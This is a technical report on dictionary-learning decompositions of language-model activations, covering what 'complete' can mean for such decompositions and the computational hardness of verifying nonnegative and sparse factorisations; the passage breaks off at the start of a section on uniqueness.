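# Dictionary-learning decompositions of neural network activations: completeness and verification

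## Dictionary decompositions and the claims made for them

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a set of directions from data and express each data vector as a combination of a few of them. It comes from neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers in the 1990s used it on natural images and other signals. Since the early 2020s, interpretability researchers have applied it to the activations of language models, which are the values a network computes between input and output. They hope that the learned directions are the units the network uses in its computation, so that each activation vector can be read as a short list of recognisable properties. How far they can rely on such a list depends on whether it leaves anything out and how they could check.

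### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

An *activation* is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers often take activations from the *residual stream* of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The residual stream is a vector to which each layer adds its output, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedded input and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The architecture fixes the vector's length, which is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small research model.

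Reading those numbers one at a time mostly fails. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and there is little reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this is because applying an invertible linear map to such a space and undoing it in the weights that follow gives the same network with entirely different coordinates.

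The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along it. When several features are present, their vectors add. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. For judging completeness, a working definition of a *feature* is a quantity the network itself represents and uses, though nobody has a very good definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

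In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), a distinction they credit to Smith (2024). The strong version looks false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and researchers have found a recurrent network that stores token position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim becomes testable only once someone names the model, the layer, the feature and the data. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, for example, the result depended on how researchers defined the feature. Linear classifiers fitted to the network's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% when the researchers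 relabelled the stones "mine" and "yours".

Dictionary learning assumes some version of the hypothesis. The same survey counts 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method.

### Superposition

*Superposition* is the idea that networks represent more features, as directions, than a layer has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions holds only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions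 forming a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, so a readout along one direction also picks up its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each on (value 1) with probability $p$, independently, and the network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. In that case $h$ is zero, just as when neither is on, and no decomposition of $h$ can recover them. At $p = 0.01$, reading the features from the sign of $h$ recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while a purely linear readout recovers at most half.

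Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, since polysemanticity can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. They add that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so finding such directions is not evidence for it either.

### The model and its two constraints

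The decomposition itself is one line:

$$x \approx Dz + b$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $d$ entries, and $D$ is the *dictionary*, a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Each column is an *atom*, one learned direction. The vector $z$ is the *code*, which holds one coefficient per atom, and its *support* is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients. The dictionary and the offset vector $b$ are the same for every activation from a given layer, while the code varies. Under superposition, the dictionary has to be *overcomplete*, with more atoms than dimensions. Much of the literature calls atoms "features" or "latents", but an atom is only a candidate feature.

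Without further constraints, the model has almost no content, because an overcomplete dictionary whose atoms span the space gives every activation infinitely many exact codes. Researchers therefore add one or both of two constraints. *Sparsity* requires that few coefficients are nonzero, on the theory that any one input involves few of a network's features. *Nonnegativity* requires that no coefficient is negative, on the theory that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients, and nonnegative matrix factorisation can do without an explicit sparsity term. Sparse autoencoders, the small one-hidden-layer networks now used for most of this work on language models, usually impose both constraints.

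A small example shows how much the constraints settle. Take two dimensions, no offset, the three atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation $(3,4)$. The code $(3,4,0)$ is exact, because three of the first atom plus four of the second make $(3,4)$. So is $(0,0,5)$, because five times $(0.6,0.8)$ is also $(3,4)$. Every other exact code lies on the line through these two:

$$z = (3 - 0.6t,\; 4 - 0.8t,\; t)$$

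Nonnegativity restricts $t$ to the range from 0 to 5, which reduces the line to a segment but still leaves infinitely many codes. Choosing the sparsest code leaves only $(0,0,5)$, at $t=5$, which has one nonzero coefficient. The code at $t=0$ has two, and those in between have three. Many algorithms instead minimise the sum of the coefficients because it is easier to handle. Here the sum is $7 - 0.4t$, which is also smallest at $t=5$.

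Nothing so far shows that the network itself uses these atoms as features. The first atom might stand for "blue", the second for "square" and the third for "blue square". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a network tracks three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A dictionary with nine atoms, one per combination, is sparser than the true description because it needs one active atom per input instead of two, but it misrepresents the network's features.

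Running the network on $(3,4)$ does not show which description is correct, because a later neuron that reads the first coordinate receives 3 under either one, as $3 \times 1$ or as $5 \times 0.6$. More activations help somewhat if blue and square vary in strength independently, because the data then fill the whole quarter-plane and the third atom fits only the points on its ray. But if the two always occur in the ratio 3 to 4, the data provide no evidence for two features, even if the network has two.

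The difficulty also arises outside toy cases. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives constraints that the atoms of any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy. One is that no optimal atom is active only when another is active. So if a network had a "poodle" feature that fires only when its "dog" feature fires, an optimal dictionary would have to represent the pair differently.

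### Four meanings of "complete"

People who call a decomposition complete may be claiming any of four things:

1. *Reconstruction*: $Dz + b$ equals the activation, or comes close.
2. *Behaviour*: the network gives the same outputs when $Dz + b$ replaces the activation.
3. *Coverage*: every feature the network uses at that layer has an atom.
4. *Uniqueness*: no other decomposition of the same kind fits as well.

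Mathematicians have a fifth usage, in which a "complete dictionary" has as many atoms as dimensions. *Square dictionary* is the safer name for this. If such a dictionary is invertible, every activation has exactly one code, so reconstruction is exact. But the dictionary cannot cover all of a layer's features if there are more features than dimensions.

Reconstruction is the easiest of the four to check, since it takes only arithmetic. The usual score is *explained variance*, one minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations:

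$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{x}_i = Dz_i + b$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Its companion is *L0*, the number of nonzero coefficients in a code, which researchers usually average over many activations. Neither figure means much without the other and without the number of atoms. A dictionary made of the coordinate axes and their negatives explains all the variance, with an L0 of up to $d$. So does a dictionary with one atom for each activation in the data set, at an L0 of 1, and it has explained nothing.

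To test the behavioural claim, one runs the network twice on the same inputs, once unchanged and once with the reconstruction replacing the original activations, and compares the outputs. Exact reconstruction guarantees that the outputs match, but approximate reconstruction does not, because squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it rather than by how much the later layers depend on it. Shi and colleagues recount a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which these two quantities differed greatly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 atoms for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a variant also trained to preserve the network's outputs used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the network's output. Even when the outputs match, the test covers only the inputs tried, and a substitute can produce the same output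 through a different computation.

Most people want coverage, which is much harder to check. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made coverage its formal aim, meaning that for every feature vector of the network, the dictionary should contain an atom approximately equal to it. Coverage is appealing because a full list of features would support negative claims, such as that a model has no feature for deceiving its user, which a list with unknown gaps can't support. But checking coverage directly requires an independent list of the network's features, and nobody has one for a trained language model.

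Partial lists of features exist for narrow tasks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) built dictionaries by hand for a task in which a model must identify which of two named people receives something. Each atom stood for one value of an attribute chosen in advance, such as the recipient's name. As few as three active atoms approximated an activation well, and swapping one atom for another edited one attribute precisely. Dictionaries learned without labels can be compared against these handmade ones, but only on the attributes chosen in advance.

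It is easier to show that a dictionary misses features than to show that it covers them all. Leask and colleagues inserted atoms from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information altogether. This test can expose a gap in the smaller dictionary, but it cannot show that the larger one is complete. The number of atoms does not measure how many features there are, because researchers choose it before training. Shi and colleagues mention a 34-million-atom dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, in which only about 12 million atoms were ever active. Coverage can also be hard to define. If the network represents the days of the week on a circle, no single atom is that feature, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the dictionary to have an atom for it.

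Uniqueness needs a convention first. Anyone can reorder the atoms, or double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, and nobody counts the result as a different decomposition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this kind of choice central: on its account the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Once the convention is in place, the property to establish is *identifiability*, that the data determine the dictionary and codes up to those harmless changes. (Where coefficients may be negative, flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients is harmless too.)

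Good reconstruction cannot establish identifiability, because for any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $M$, the dictionary $DM$ with codes $M^{-1}z$ gives exactly the same reconstructions as $D$ with $z$. Only the constraints can rule out these alternatives, and whether they do depends on the data. Confirming uniqueness therefore requires a theorem and some reason to believe that real activations meet its assumptions.

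Some of the four claims can hold without the others. The dictionary of coordinate axes and their negatives fully satisfies the first two but supports neither of the others. A dictionary could also be the unique best one of its size and still lack half the network's features because that size was too small.

### Checking a factorisation and checking that it is the best one

If the columns of a matrix $X$ are $N$ activations with the offset subtracted, and the columns of $Z$ are their codes, the model becomes a matrix factorisation, $X \approx DZ$. Anyone given $D$ and $Z$ can check them by comparing their product with $X$, looking for negative entries in $Z$, and counting the nonzero ones. With an average L0 of $k$, the multiplication takes about $d \times k \times N$ steps, far less computation than the search that found the factors. The pair works as a *certificate* that a factorisation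 this small and this sparse exists. A certificate is a short piece of evidence from which a claim can be checked without repeating the search.

The claim that no smaller, sparser or different factorisation exists is of another kind, because it covers every possible dictionary and code. $D$ and $Z$ alone are not evidence for it, though a single counterexample is still enough to refute it. In the three-atom example, $(0,0,5)$ shows that $(3,4,0)$ is neither the sparsest exact code nor the only one. Confirming that $(0,0,5)$ is the unique sparsest exact code is also easy, but only because the example is tiny. A nonzero activation needs at least one atom, and only the third atom points along $(3,4)$. This settles the code only for a fixed dictionary, and leaves open whether those were the right three atoms.

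At working scale, the same inspection is infeasible. One of the dictionaries Leask and colleagues examined has 16,384 atoms. If a code can use 50 of them, a single activation has roughly $10^{146}$ possible supports, even with the dictionary fixed. The exact versions of these problems are NP-hard in the worst case, though the large count alone does not prove this, since a good algorithm may not need to enumerate the supports.

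The rank of $DZ$ cannot exceed the number of atoms, so an exact factorisation of $X$ needs at least as many atoms as the rank of $X$, which standard linear algebra computes quickly. This lower bound is close to useless for activations in superposition, because the rank of $X$ is at most $d$ and the dictionaries in dispute all have more than $d$ atoms.

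## How hard exact factorisation is

An algorithm is considered fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast algorithm can check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. To prove a new problem NP-hard, one gives a *reduction*, which rewrites each instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. A problem is *strongly* NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small.

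### Exact NMF as a problem in geometry

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) writes a nonnegative matrix $X$ as a product $DZ$ of two nonnegative matrices. The smallest number of atoms that gives an exact factorisation is the *nonnegative rank* of $X$. It is at least the ordinary rank and at most the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. Vavasis (2008) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that even deciding whether the two ranks are equal is NP-hard.

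The proof restates the algebraic problem as a geometric one, which Gillis (2017) describes in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. Suppose $X$ is nonnegative with rank $k$ and must be factorised with $k$ atoms. Rescaling columns does not affect whether a factorisation exists, so let the entries of every activation and every atom sum to 1. The coefficients in each code then also sum to 1, so each activation is a weighted average of atoms. The activations must therefore lie inside the solid whose corners are the atoms, and the atoms must lie inside the region of nonnegative vectors. Because $D$ has the same rank as $X$, the activations and atoms all lie in a flat space of $k-1$ dimensions. In that space, the nonnegative region is a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and the $k$ atoms are the corners of a *simplex*, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in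 three. A factorisation exists exactly when some simplex contains all the activations and stays inside the nonnegative region.

When $k=2$, the space is a line and the nonnegative region is an interval. An interval is already a simplex, so a factorisation always exists. When $k=3$, a factorisation requires a triangle that fits between two polygons, and such a triangle does not always exist.

The hardness proof builds on a small case with exactly two solutions. The outer polygon is the unit square, and a triangle inside it must cover the points $(0,\tfrac12)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$. The first two points lie on opposite sides of the square. A triangle has no parallel edges, so it cannot have an edge along both sides, and one of these two points must be a corner of the triangle. To cover the remaining points, the triangle must then have the whole opposite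 side of the square as an edge. Only two triangles fit, one pointing left and one pointing right.

That choice works as a switch between "true" and "false". The known hard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $p$ variables satisfies $q$ clauses, each an "or" of three terms. Vavasis builds a polytope in $3p+q$ dimensions, with a copy of the switch for each variable and an extra coordinate for each clause. One additional point leaves room in each clause coordinate for 2.5 false terms. Because the number of false terms is a whole number, a simplex can cover that point only if every clause has at most two false terms, and so at least one true term. A simplex therefore fits exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution.

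Placing all the corners at once is the hard part. Vavasis also shows that if every corner but one is known, the possible positions of the last corner are the solutions to a system of linear inequalities, which is easy to solve.

When no simplex fits, the nonnegative rank exceeds the ordinary rank. Gillis illustrates this with a family of 6-by-6 matrices of rank 3, each pictured as a hexagon inside a larger hexagon. If the inner hexagon is half the size of the outer one, a triangle fits between them and the nonnegative rank is 3. If it is two-thirds the size, a triangle no longer fits but a rectangle does, so the nonnegative rank is 4. For larger inner hexagons it is 5, even when the two hexagons coincide. No pentagon fits between two identical hexagons, so the five atoms cannot all lie in the plane. They are the corners of a three-dimensional solid that contains the hexagon. The gap can be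 much wider. Moitra (2016), in *An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank*, cites $n$-by-$n$ matrices of rank 3 whose nonnegative rank is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

### Polynomial time for a fixed number of atoms

The reduction from 3-SAT works only if the number of atoms grows with the matrix. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) proved in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that exact NMF takes polynomial time when the number of atoms $r$ is fixed. They started from the older idea of treating every entry of $D$ and $Z$ as an unknown and writing $X = DZ$ as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. General algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, which is $r(d+N)$ for a matrix of $N$ activations with $d$ entries each.

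Arora and colleagues made the number of unknowns independent of $d$ and $N$. If the atoms are linearly independent, a single linear map turns every activation into its code, so the algorithm only has to solve for the entries of that map and of a similar one for the rows. If the atoms are dependent, different activations may need different maps, and the number of maps can grow exponentially with $r$. Their general algorithm therefore took time $(dN)^{O(r^2 2^r)}$. Moitra then expressed all the maps in terms of the same $2r^2$ unknowns, which lowered the running time to $(dN)^{O(r^2)}$.

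There is probably not much room for improvement. Arora and colleagues showed that an exact algorithm running in time $(dN)^{o(r)}$, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $r$, would solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. This would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption that is stronger than P ≠ NP. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to $r$, which leaves only the range between $r$ and $r^2$ unresolved.

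These running times are polynomial but very large, even for small matrices. In *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Leplat, Nesterov and colleagues (2023) ignore the hidden constants and still get about $7 \times 10^{10}$ steps for a 4-by-4 matrix with three atoms, and $2 \times 10^{22}$ for a 5-by-5 matrix with four. By the same formula, a million activations with 512 entries and ten atoms would take about $10^{871}$ steps. In *Heuristics for Exact Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Vandaele, Gillis and colleagues (2014) tried existing solvers on a 4-by-4 matrix with three atoms, the smallest case in which the answer is not automatic. Mathematica ran out of memory, and QEPCAD, a program dedicated to this kind of system, also failed. Their own heuristics factored matrices with a few dozen rows, but a heuristic's failure to find a factorisation does not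 prove that none exists.

### The best approximation with two atoms

Real data contain noise, so the usual goal is to minimise squared error rather than match the data exactly. Without sign constraints this is easy for any number of atoms, because a standard matrix computation, the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), gives the best approximation of each rank. One-atom NMF is also easy, because the SVD's one-atom approximation of nonnegative data is itself nonnegative. With two atoms the SVD's approximation can contain negative entries, and the complexity of that case was an open question until 2026. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026), an October preprint, proves that it is strongly NP-hard. A month earlier, Colbrook posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness in a public repository, which reports checks by AI agents but no outside human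 review.

The reduction starts from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph ($n$ points with links between some of them) contains $J$ points that are all linked to each other. Vandaele turns the graph into a matrix with $n+1$ rows and columns. Its main $n$-by-$n$ block has a large number, $L = 20n^3$, on the diagonal, a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for each unlinked pair. Every entry in the extra row and column is $L$, except the corner where they meet, which is $(1 + 1/n)L^2$.

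These border entries are so large that any good approximation has to match them closely, and this ties down one of the two atoms. That atom also adds $n/(n+1)$ to every entry of the main block. Subtracting it leaves a block $C$ with these entries:

- $L - \frac{n}{n+1}$ on the diagonal
- $\frac{1}{n+1}$ for each linked pair
- $-\frac{n}{n+1}$ for each unlinked pair

The second atom can only add to the approximation. Adding reduces the error at linked pairs and increases it at unlinked ones, where the first atom has already overshot. The best second atom therefore spreads its weight evenly over a clique, and a larger clique gives a smaller error. If $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, the smallest squared error with the first atom held in place is

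$$\lVert C \rVert^2 - \left(L - 1 + \frac{\omega}{n+1}\right)^2$$

Letting both atoms vary can reduce the error further, but by at most $20n^2$. The value of $L$ makes the errors for consecutive clique sizes differ by more than that, so computing the smallest error would also give $\omega$.

The paper works through a graph with six points whose largest clique is $\{1,3,4,6\}$. The error levels for consecutive clique sizes are about 1,234 apart, and moving both atoms can lower the error by at most 720. A heuristic found a factorisation with an error of about 93,271,278, just under the level for a clique of four. Its second atom has nearly all its weight on the four points of the largest clique.

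Squared error barely separates the right atom from a wrong one here. Points 1, 2 and 3 also form a clique, and a second atom on those three gives an error only about 0.0013% higher. A search that stopped there would have reconstructed the matrix almost perfectly with the wrong atom.

Guarantees for approximate answers exist, but they are loose. If some NMF with $r$ atoms has relative error $\varepsilon$, an algorithm by Arora and colleagues finds one with relative error of order $r^{1/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, in polynomial time for fixed $r$ and $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is at least ten times the original error, ignoring constants. The guarantee bounds only the error, so the algorithm may still find the wrong atoms.

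The table below restates Vandaele's summary of known results in this report's terms. Both factors must be nonnegative in all three columns.

| Number of atoms | Exact factorisation | Best approximation, nonnegative data | Best approximation, data of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for one atom, strongly NP-hard for two | NP-hard already for one |
| Part of the input | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

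### Data of either sign

Most activations, including those in the residual stream, have entries of either sign, which puts them in the last column. Gillis and Glineur (2008) proved in *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* that this case is NP-hard for every fixed number of atoms. They start from a table of 0s and 1s that records links between the members of two groups, and replace every 0 with a large negative number. One nonnegative atom with nonnegative coefficients can only produce nonnegative entries, and a positive entry in the place of a large negative number adds a large error. The best approximation therefore covers a block of 1s, and the largest block gives the smallest error. Finding that block is a known NP-hard problem.

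This theorem does not quite describe the dictionaries in use, which usually let atoms have either sign and constrain only the codes. That version is *semi-NMF*, and its one-atom case is hard too. The argument is short and uses an identity by Belachew and Gillis on which Vandaele's proof also relies. Given a graph with $n$ points, build a matrix $X$ with one column per point:

1. For each linked pair, add a row with a 1 in both columns.
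2. For each unlinked pair, add $n$ rows with a 1 in one column and a −1 in the other.
3. Add rows with a single 1 until every column has the same squared length $s$.

If $v$ is a nonnegative coefficient vector of unit length, the best atom for it is $Xv$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert X \rVert^2 - \lVert Xv \rVert^2$. By the identity, the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ is $s - 1 + \omega$, so the smallest error again determines the size of the largest clique.

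*Exact* semi-NMF, on the other hand, is easy because its constraints are so weak. Any matrix of rank $k$ has an exact semi-NMF with $k+1$ atoms. If the atoms point to the corners of a simplex around the origin, every vector in the $k$-dimensional space spanned by the data is a nonnegative combination of them. The same dictionary would work for any other data in that space, so it is not informative about these data. When atoms can have either sign, an exact factorisation is not very informative unless it is also sparse.

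### Certificates that fewer atoms will not do

The factors certify that a given number of atoms is enough, but showing that fewer will not do takes a lower bound. Sometimes that too has a very short certificate. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first and last rows add up to $(1,1,1,1)$, and so do the middle two, so the rows are dependent and $M$ has rank 3. Its nonnegative rank is 4. The certificate is four (row, column) positions where $M$ has a 1: $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,4)$.

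In an exact NMF, each atom and its coefficients contribute a table of nonnegative numbers, and these tables add up to $M$. Since nonnegative numbers can't cancel, every table must be 0 wherever $M$ is 0. If one atom contributed to both $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$, it would be positive in rows 1 and 2 and its coefficients would be positive in columns 1 and 3, so it would also contribute to $(1,3)$, where $M$ is 0. The zeros at $(3,1)$, $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(4,2)$ rule out the other five pairs in the same way. No two of the positions can share an atom, so $M$ needs at least four atoms. Four are enough, because $M$ times the identity matrix is $M$.

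A list like this is a *fooling set*, and checking this one takes six look-ups. Geometry gives the same result. The four columns of $M$ are the corners of a square that fills the whole nonnegative region, so any triangle containing the square would extend outside that region.

Fooling sets do not always give the true nonnegative rank, because they depend only on where the zeros are. The rectangle covering bound that Vandaele and colleagues describe, which is the smallest number of blocks without zeros that cover all the nonzero entries, has the same limitation. Replacing every 0 in $M$ with a small enough positive number does not lower the nonnegative rank, by a continuity theorem that Gillis quotes, but it lowers both bounds to 1. One of the hexagon matrices has entries proportional to 1, 4 and 7, so it has no zeros, and its nonnegative rank is 5. Measured data seldom contain exact zeros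 in places that would make these bounds useful.

Other lower bounds also use the sizes of the entries, but they can fall short too. In 2014 the best bounds that Vandaele and colleagues had for the 32-by-32 matrix with entries $(i-j)^2$, whose ordinary rank is 3, were 9 from below and 10 from above. Complexity theory also gives a general reason to expect such gaps. Exact NMF is NP-hard, so if every claim that a matrix needs more than $r$ atoms had a short certificate that a fast algorithm could check, every question in NP would have such certificates for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers. Most complexity theorists doubt that.

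Working with a sample of activations does not avoid the problem, because even a large sample may need fewer atoms than the full set. A matrix of ordinary rank $k$ always contains a $k$-by-$k$ submatrix of rank $k$. Moitra shows that nonnegative rank has no equivalent property, since even a very large submatrix may have a lower nonnegative rank than the full matrix.

Irrational numbers complicate the easy direction, which is to exhibit the factors. Gillis reports that Shitov and, independently, Chistikov and colleagues found matrices of rational numbers whose smallest exact NMF needs irrational entries. Nobody can write such factors out in full as decimals or fractions, and multiplying rounded versions shows only that $X$ is close to a matrix with that nonnegative rank. In their experiments, Vandaele and colleagues counted a factorisation as exact once its relative error fell to $10^{-6}$,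 which is sensible but not a proof. Gillis concludes that computing nonnegative rank is not in NP. The result doesn't seem to establish this, since a certificate could describe the irrational entries indirectly, for example as roots of polynomials, or take some other form.

### Sparse codes and sparse dictionaries

Separate hardness results for sparsity also apply to data with negative entries. Even with a known dictionary, finding the code with the fewest nonzero coefficients for a single activation is strongly NP-hard, whether the reconstruction must be exact or only within some tolerance. The usual reference is Natarajan (1995).

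Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, shows why it is hard to find an exact code with few nonzero entries, using a reduction from *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Each dimension stands for an item and each atom for a set, with a 1 in the dimension of every item in the set and a 0 elsewhere. The activation is all ones. The sets whose atoms appear in an exact code must together contain every item, because a missed item would leave a 0 in its dimension. If some $k$ sets contain every item exactly once, a coefficient of 1 on each of their atoms gives an exact code with $k$ nonzero entries. Those coefficients are positive, so requiring nonnegative codes does not make the problem easier.

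Finding a nearly sparsest code is also hard. For some set cover instances with $d$ items, it is NP-hard to tell whether $k$ sets contain every item exactly once or every cover needs about $k \ln d$ sets. An algorithm that always came within a smaller factor than this $\ln d$ of the sparsest code would distinguish the two cases. Exhaustive search is impractical, since even 4,096 atoms with 40 active allow about $3 \times 10^{96}$ supports.

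Having to find the dictionary as well as the codes adds a separate difficulty. Tillmann fixes the number of atoms and asks for the dictionary and codes that satisfy $DZ = X$ with the fewest nonzero coefficients in total. This is strongly NP-hard even for square dictionaries, where finding the codes is trivial and all the difficulty lies in choosing the atoms. The reduction is from the problem of finding an invertible matrix $B$ that makes $BX$ as sparse as possible, which is equivalent to the dictionary problem with $D = B^{-1}$ and $Z = BX$.

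The dictionary problem is hard to approximate within an even larger factor. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of $2^{(\log d)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ of the minimum. This factor grows faster than any power of $\log d$ but more slowly than any power of $d$. The theorem covers exact reconstruction with coefficients of either sign, so it does not directly apply to methods that accept some error in exchange for sparsity.

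These are results about arbitrary dictionaries, and some dictionaries are much better behaved. The best-known condition for good behaviour is the *restricted isometry property*, from the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. A dictionary with atoms of length 1 has the property at order $k$ if there is a constant $\delta_k < 1$ such that

$$(1-\delta_k)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_k)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

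for every $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. When $\delta_k$ is small, any $k$ atoms are nearly perpendicular to one another.

If the property holds at order $2k$, no activation has two different exact codes with $k$ or fewer active atoms. The difference between two such codes would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would map it to zero, which would violate the left-hand inequality. If the constant is also small enough, fast algorithms find the sparsest code, for instance by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

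Unfortunately, computing the smallest valid $\delta_k$ is itself NP-hard, and CLIQUE again shows why. Make one atom of length 1 for each point of a graph. Let two atoms have an inner product of $1/s$ if their points share a link and 0 if they do not, where $s$ is at least the largest number of links at any point. Among codes with $k$ active atoms, the ratio $\lVert Dz \rVert^2 / \lVert z \rVert^2$ can stray from 1 by at most $(k-1)/s$, and it strays that far only if the $k$ points form a clique. So $\delta_k$ equals $(k-1)/s$ if the graph has a clique of size $k$, and is smaller otherwise. (Adding a separate overcomplete block of nearly perpendicular atoms extends the argument to overcomplete dictionaries.)

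A fast test uses the fact that $\delta_k$ is at most $(k-1)\mu$ if no two atoms have an absolute inner product larger than $\mu$, but it is too weak for dictionaries of realistic size. Among 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute inner product of at least 0.041. The test therefore cannot certify any order above 25, however good the dictionary is, while uniqueness for codes with 40 active atoms requires order 80. Random dictionaries satisfy near-isometry with high probability at suitable sizes, but a trained dictionary is not random. One alternative is to require near-isometry only for codes that occur in the data.

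### From worst cases to trained networks

All these theorems concern algorithms that must succeed on every input, and the inputs on which they fail are unusual. Vandaele's 7-by-7 example has entries ranging from 0 to 21,772,800. It is still open whether two-atom NMF stays hard when the entries are whole numbers below some fixed bound. None of the theorems is about the activations of trained networks, which may well be easy instances, since nothing in training pushes a network to encode cliques in its activations.

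Experience with NMF gives some support to this. Arora and colleagues wrote in 2011 that heuristics overwhelmingly find good enough factorisations in practice, and they proved that exact factorisation is fast for a special class of matrices, called *separable*. When Vandaele and colleagues multiplied random nonnegative factors to make 50-by-50 matrices with ten atoms, most algorithms found an exact factorisation from most starting points. The matrices also had ordinary rank 10, so an exact factorisation needed at least ten atoms.

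This experience may not carry over to the dictionaries used on language models. The random matrices had fewer atoms than dimensions, so the ordinary rank could certify the answer, which it cannot do for an overcomplete dictionary. Arora and colleagues called an explanation with linearly dependent atoms "seriously deficient" because some data points then have alternative codes that use entirely different atoms. Overcomplete dictionaries always have dependent atoms and rely on sparsity to choose between the codes, and the hardness results for sparse coding apply to that choice.

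Unless P = NP, worst-case hardness rules out a fast algorithm with a guarantee that holds for all data. The standard NMF algorithms guarantee at most that they approach a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. The convergence of a training run is therefore no evidence that its dictionary is the sparsest or the best-fitting one. That claim requires either an argument from properties of the particular activations or a certificate for the particular matrix. Failing to find a better dictionary is a poor substitute for either. Vandaele and colleagues recount that Beasley and Laffey once conjectured that the matrix of squared distances between $n$ different points on a line always has nonnegative rank $n$. An ordinary NMF algorithm, restarted many times, then factored a 6-by-6 example with five atoms, one fewer than the conjecture required.

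## When the factorisation is unique and can be found quickly

Worst-case hardness leaves room for data that are easy to factorise, but an exact factorisation can be easy to find and still not be the only one. Take the activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ as the columns of a matrix, and write $I$ for the identity matrix:

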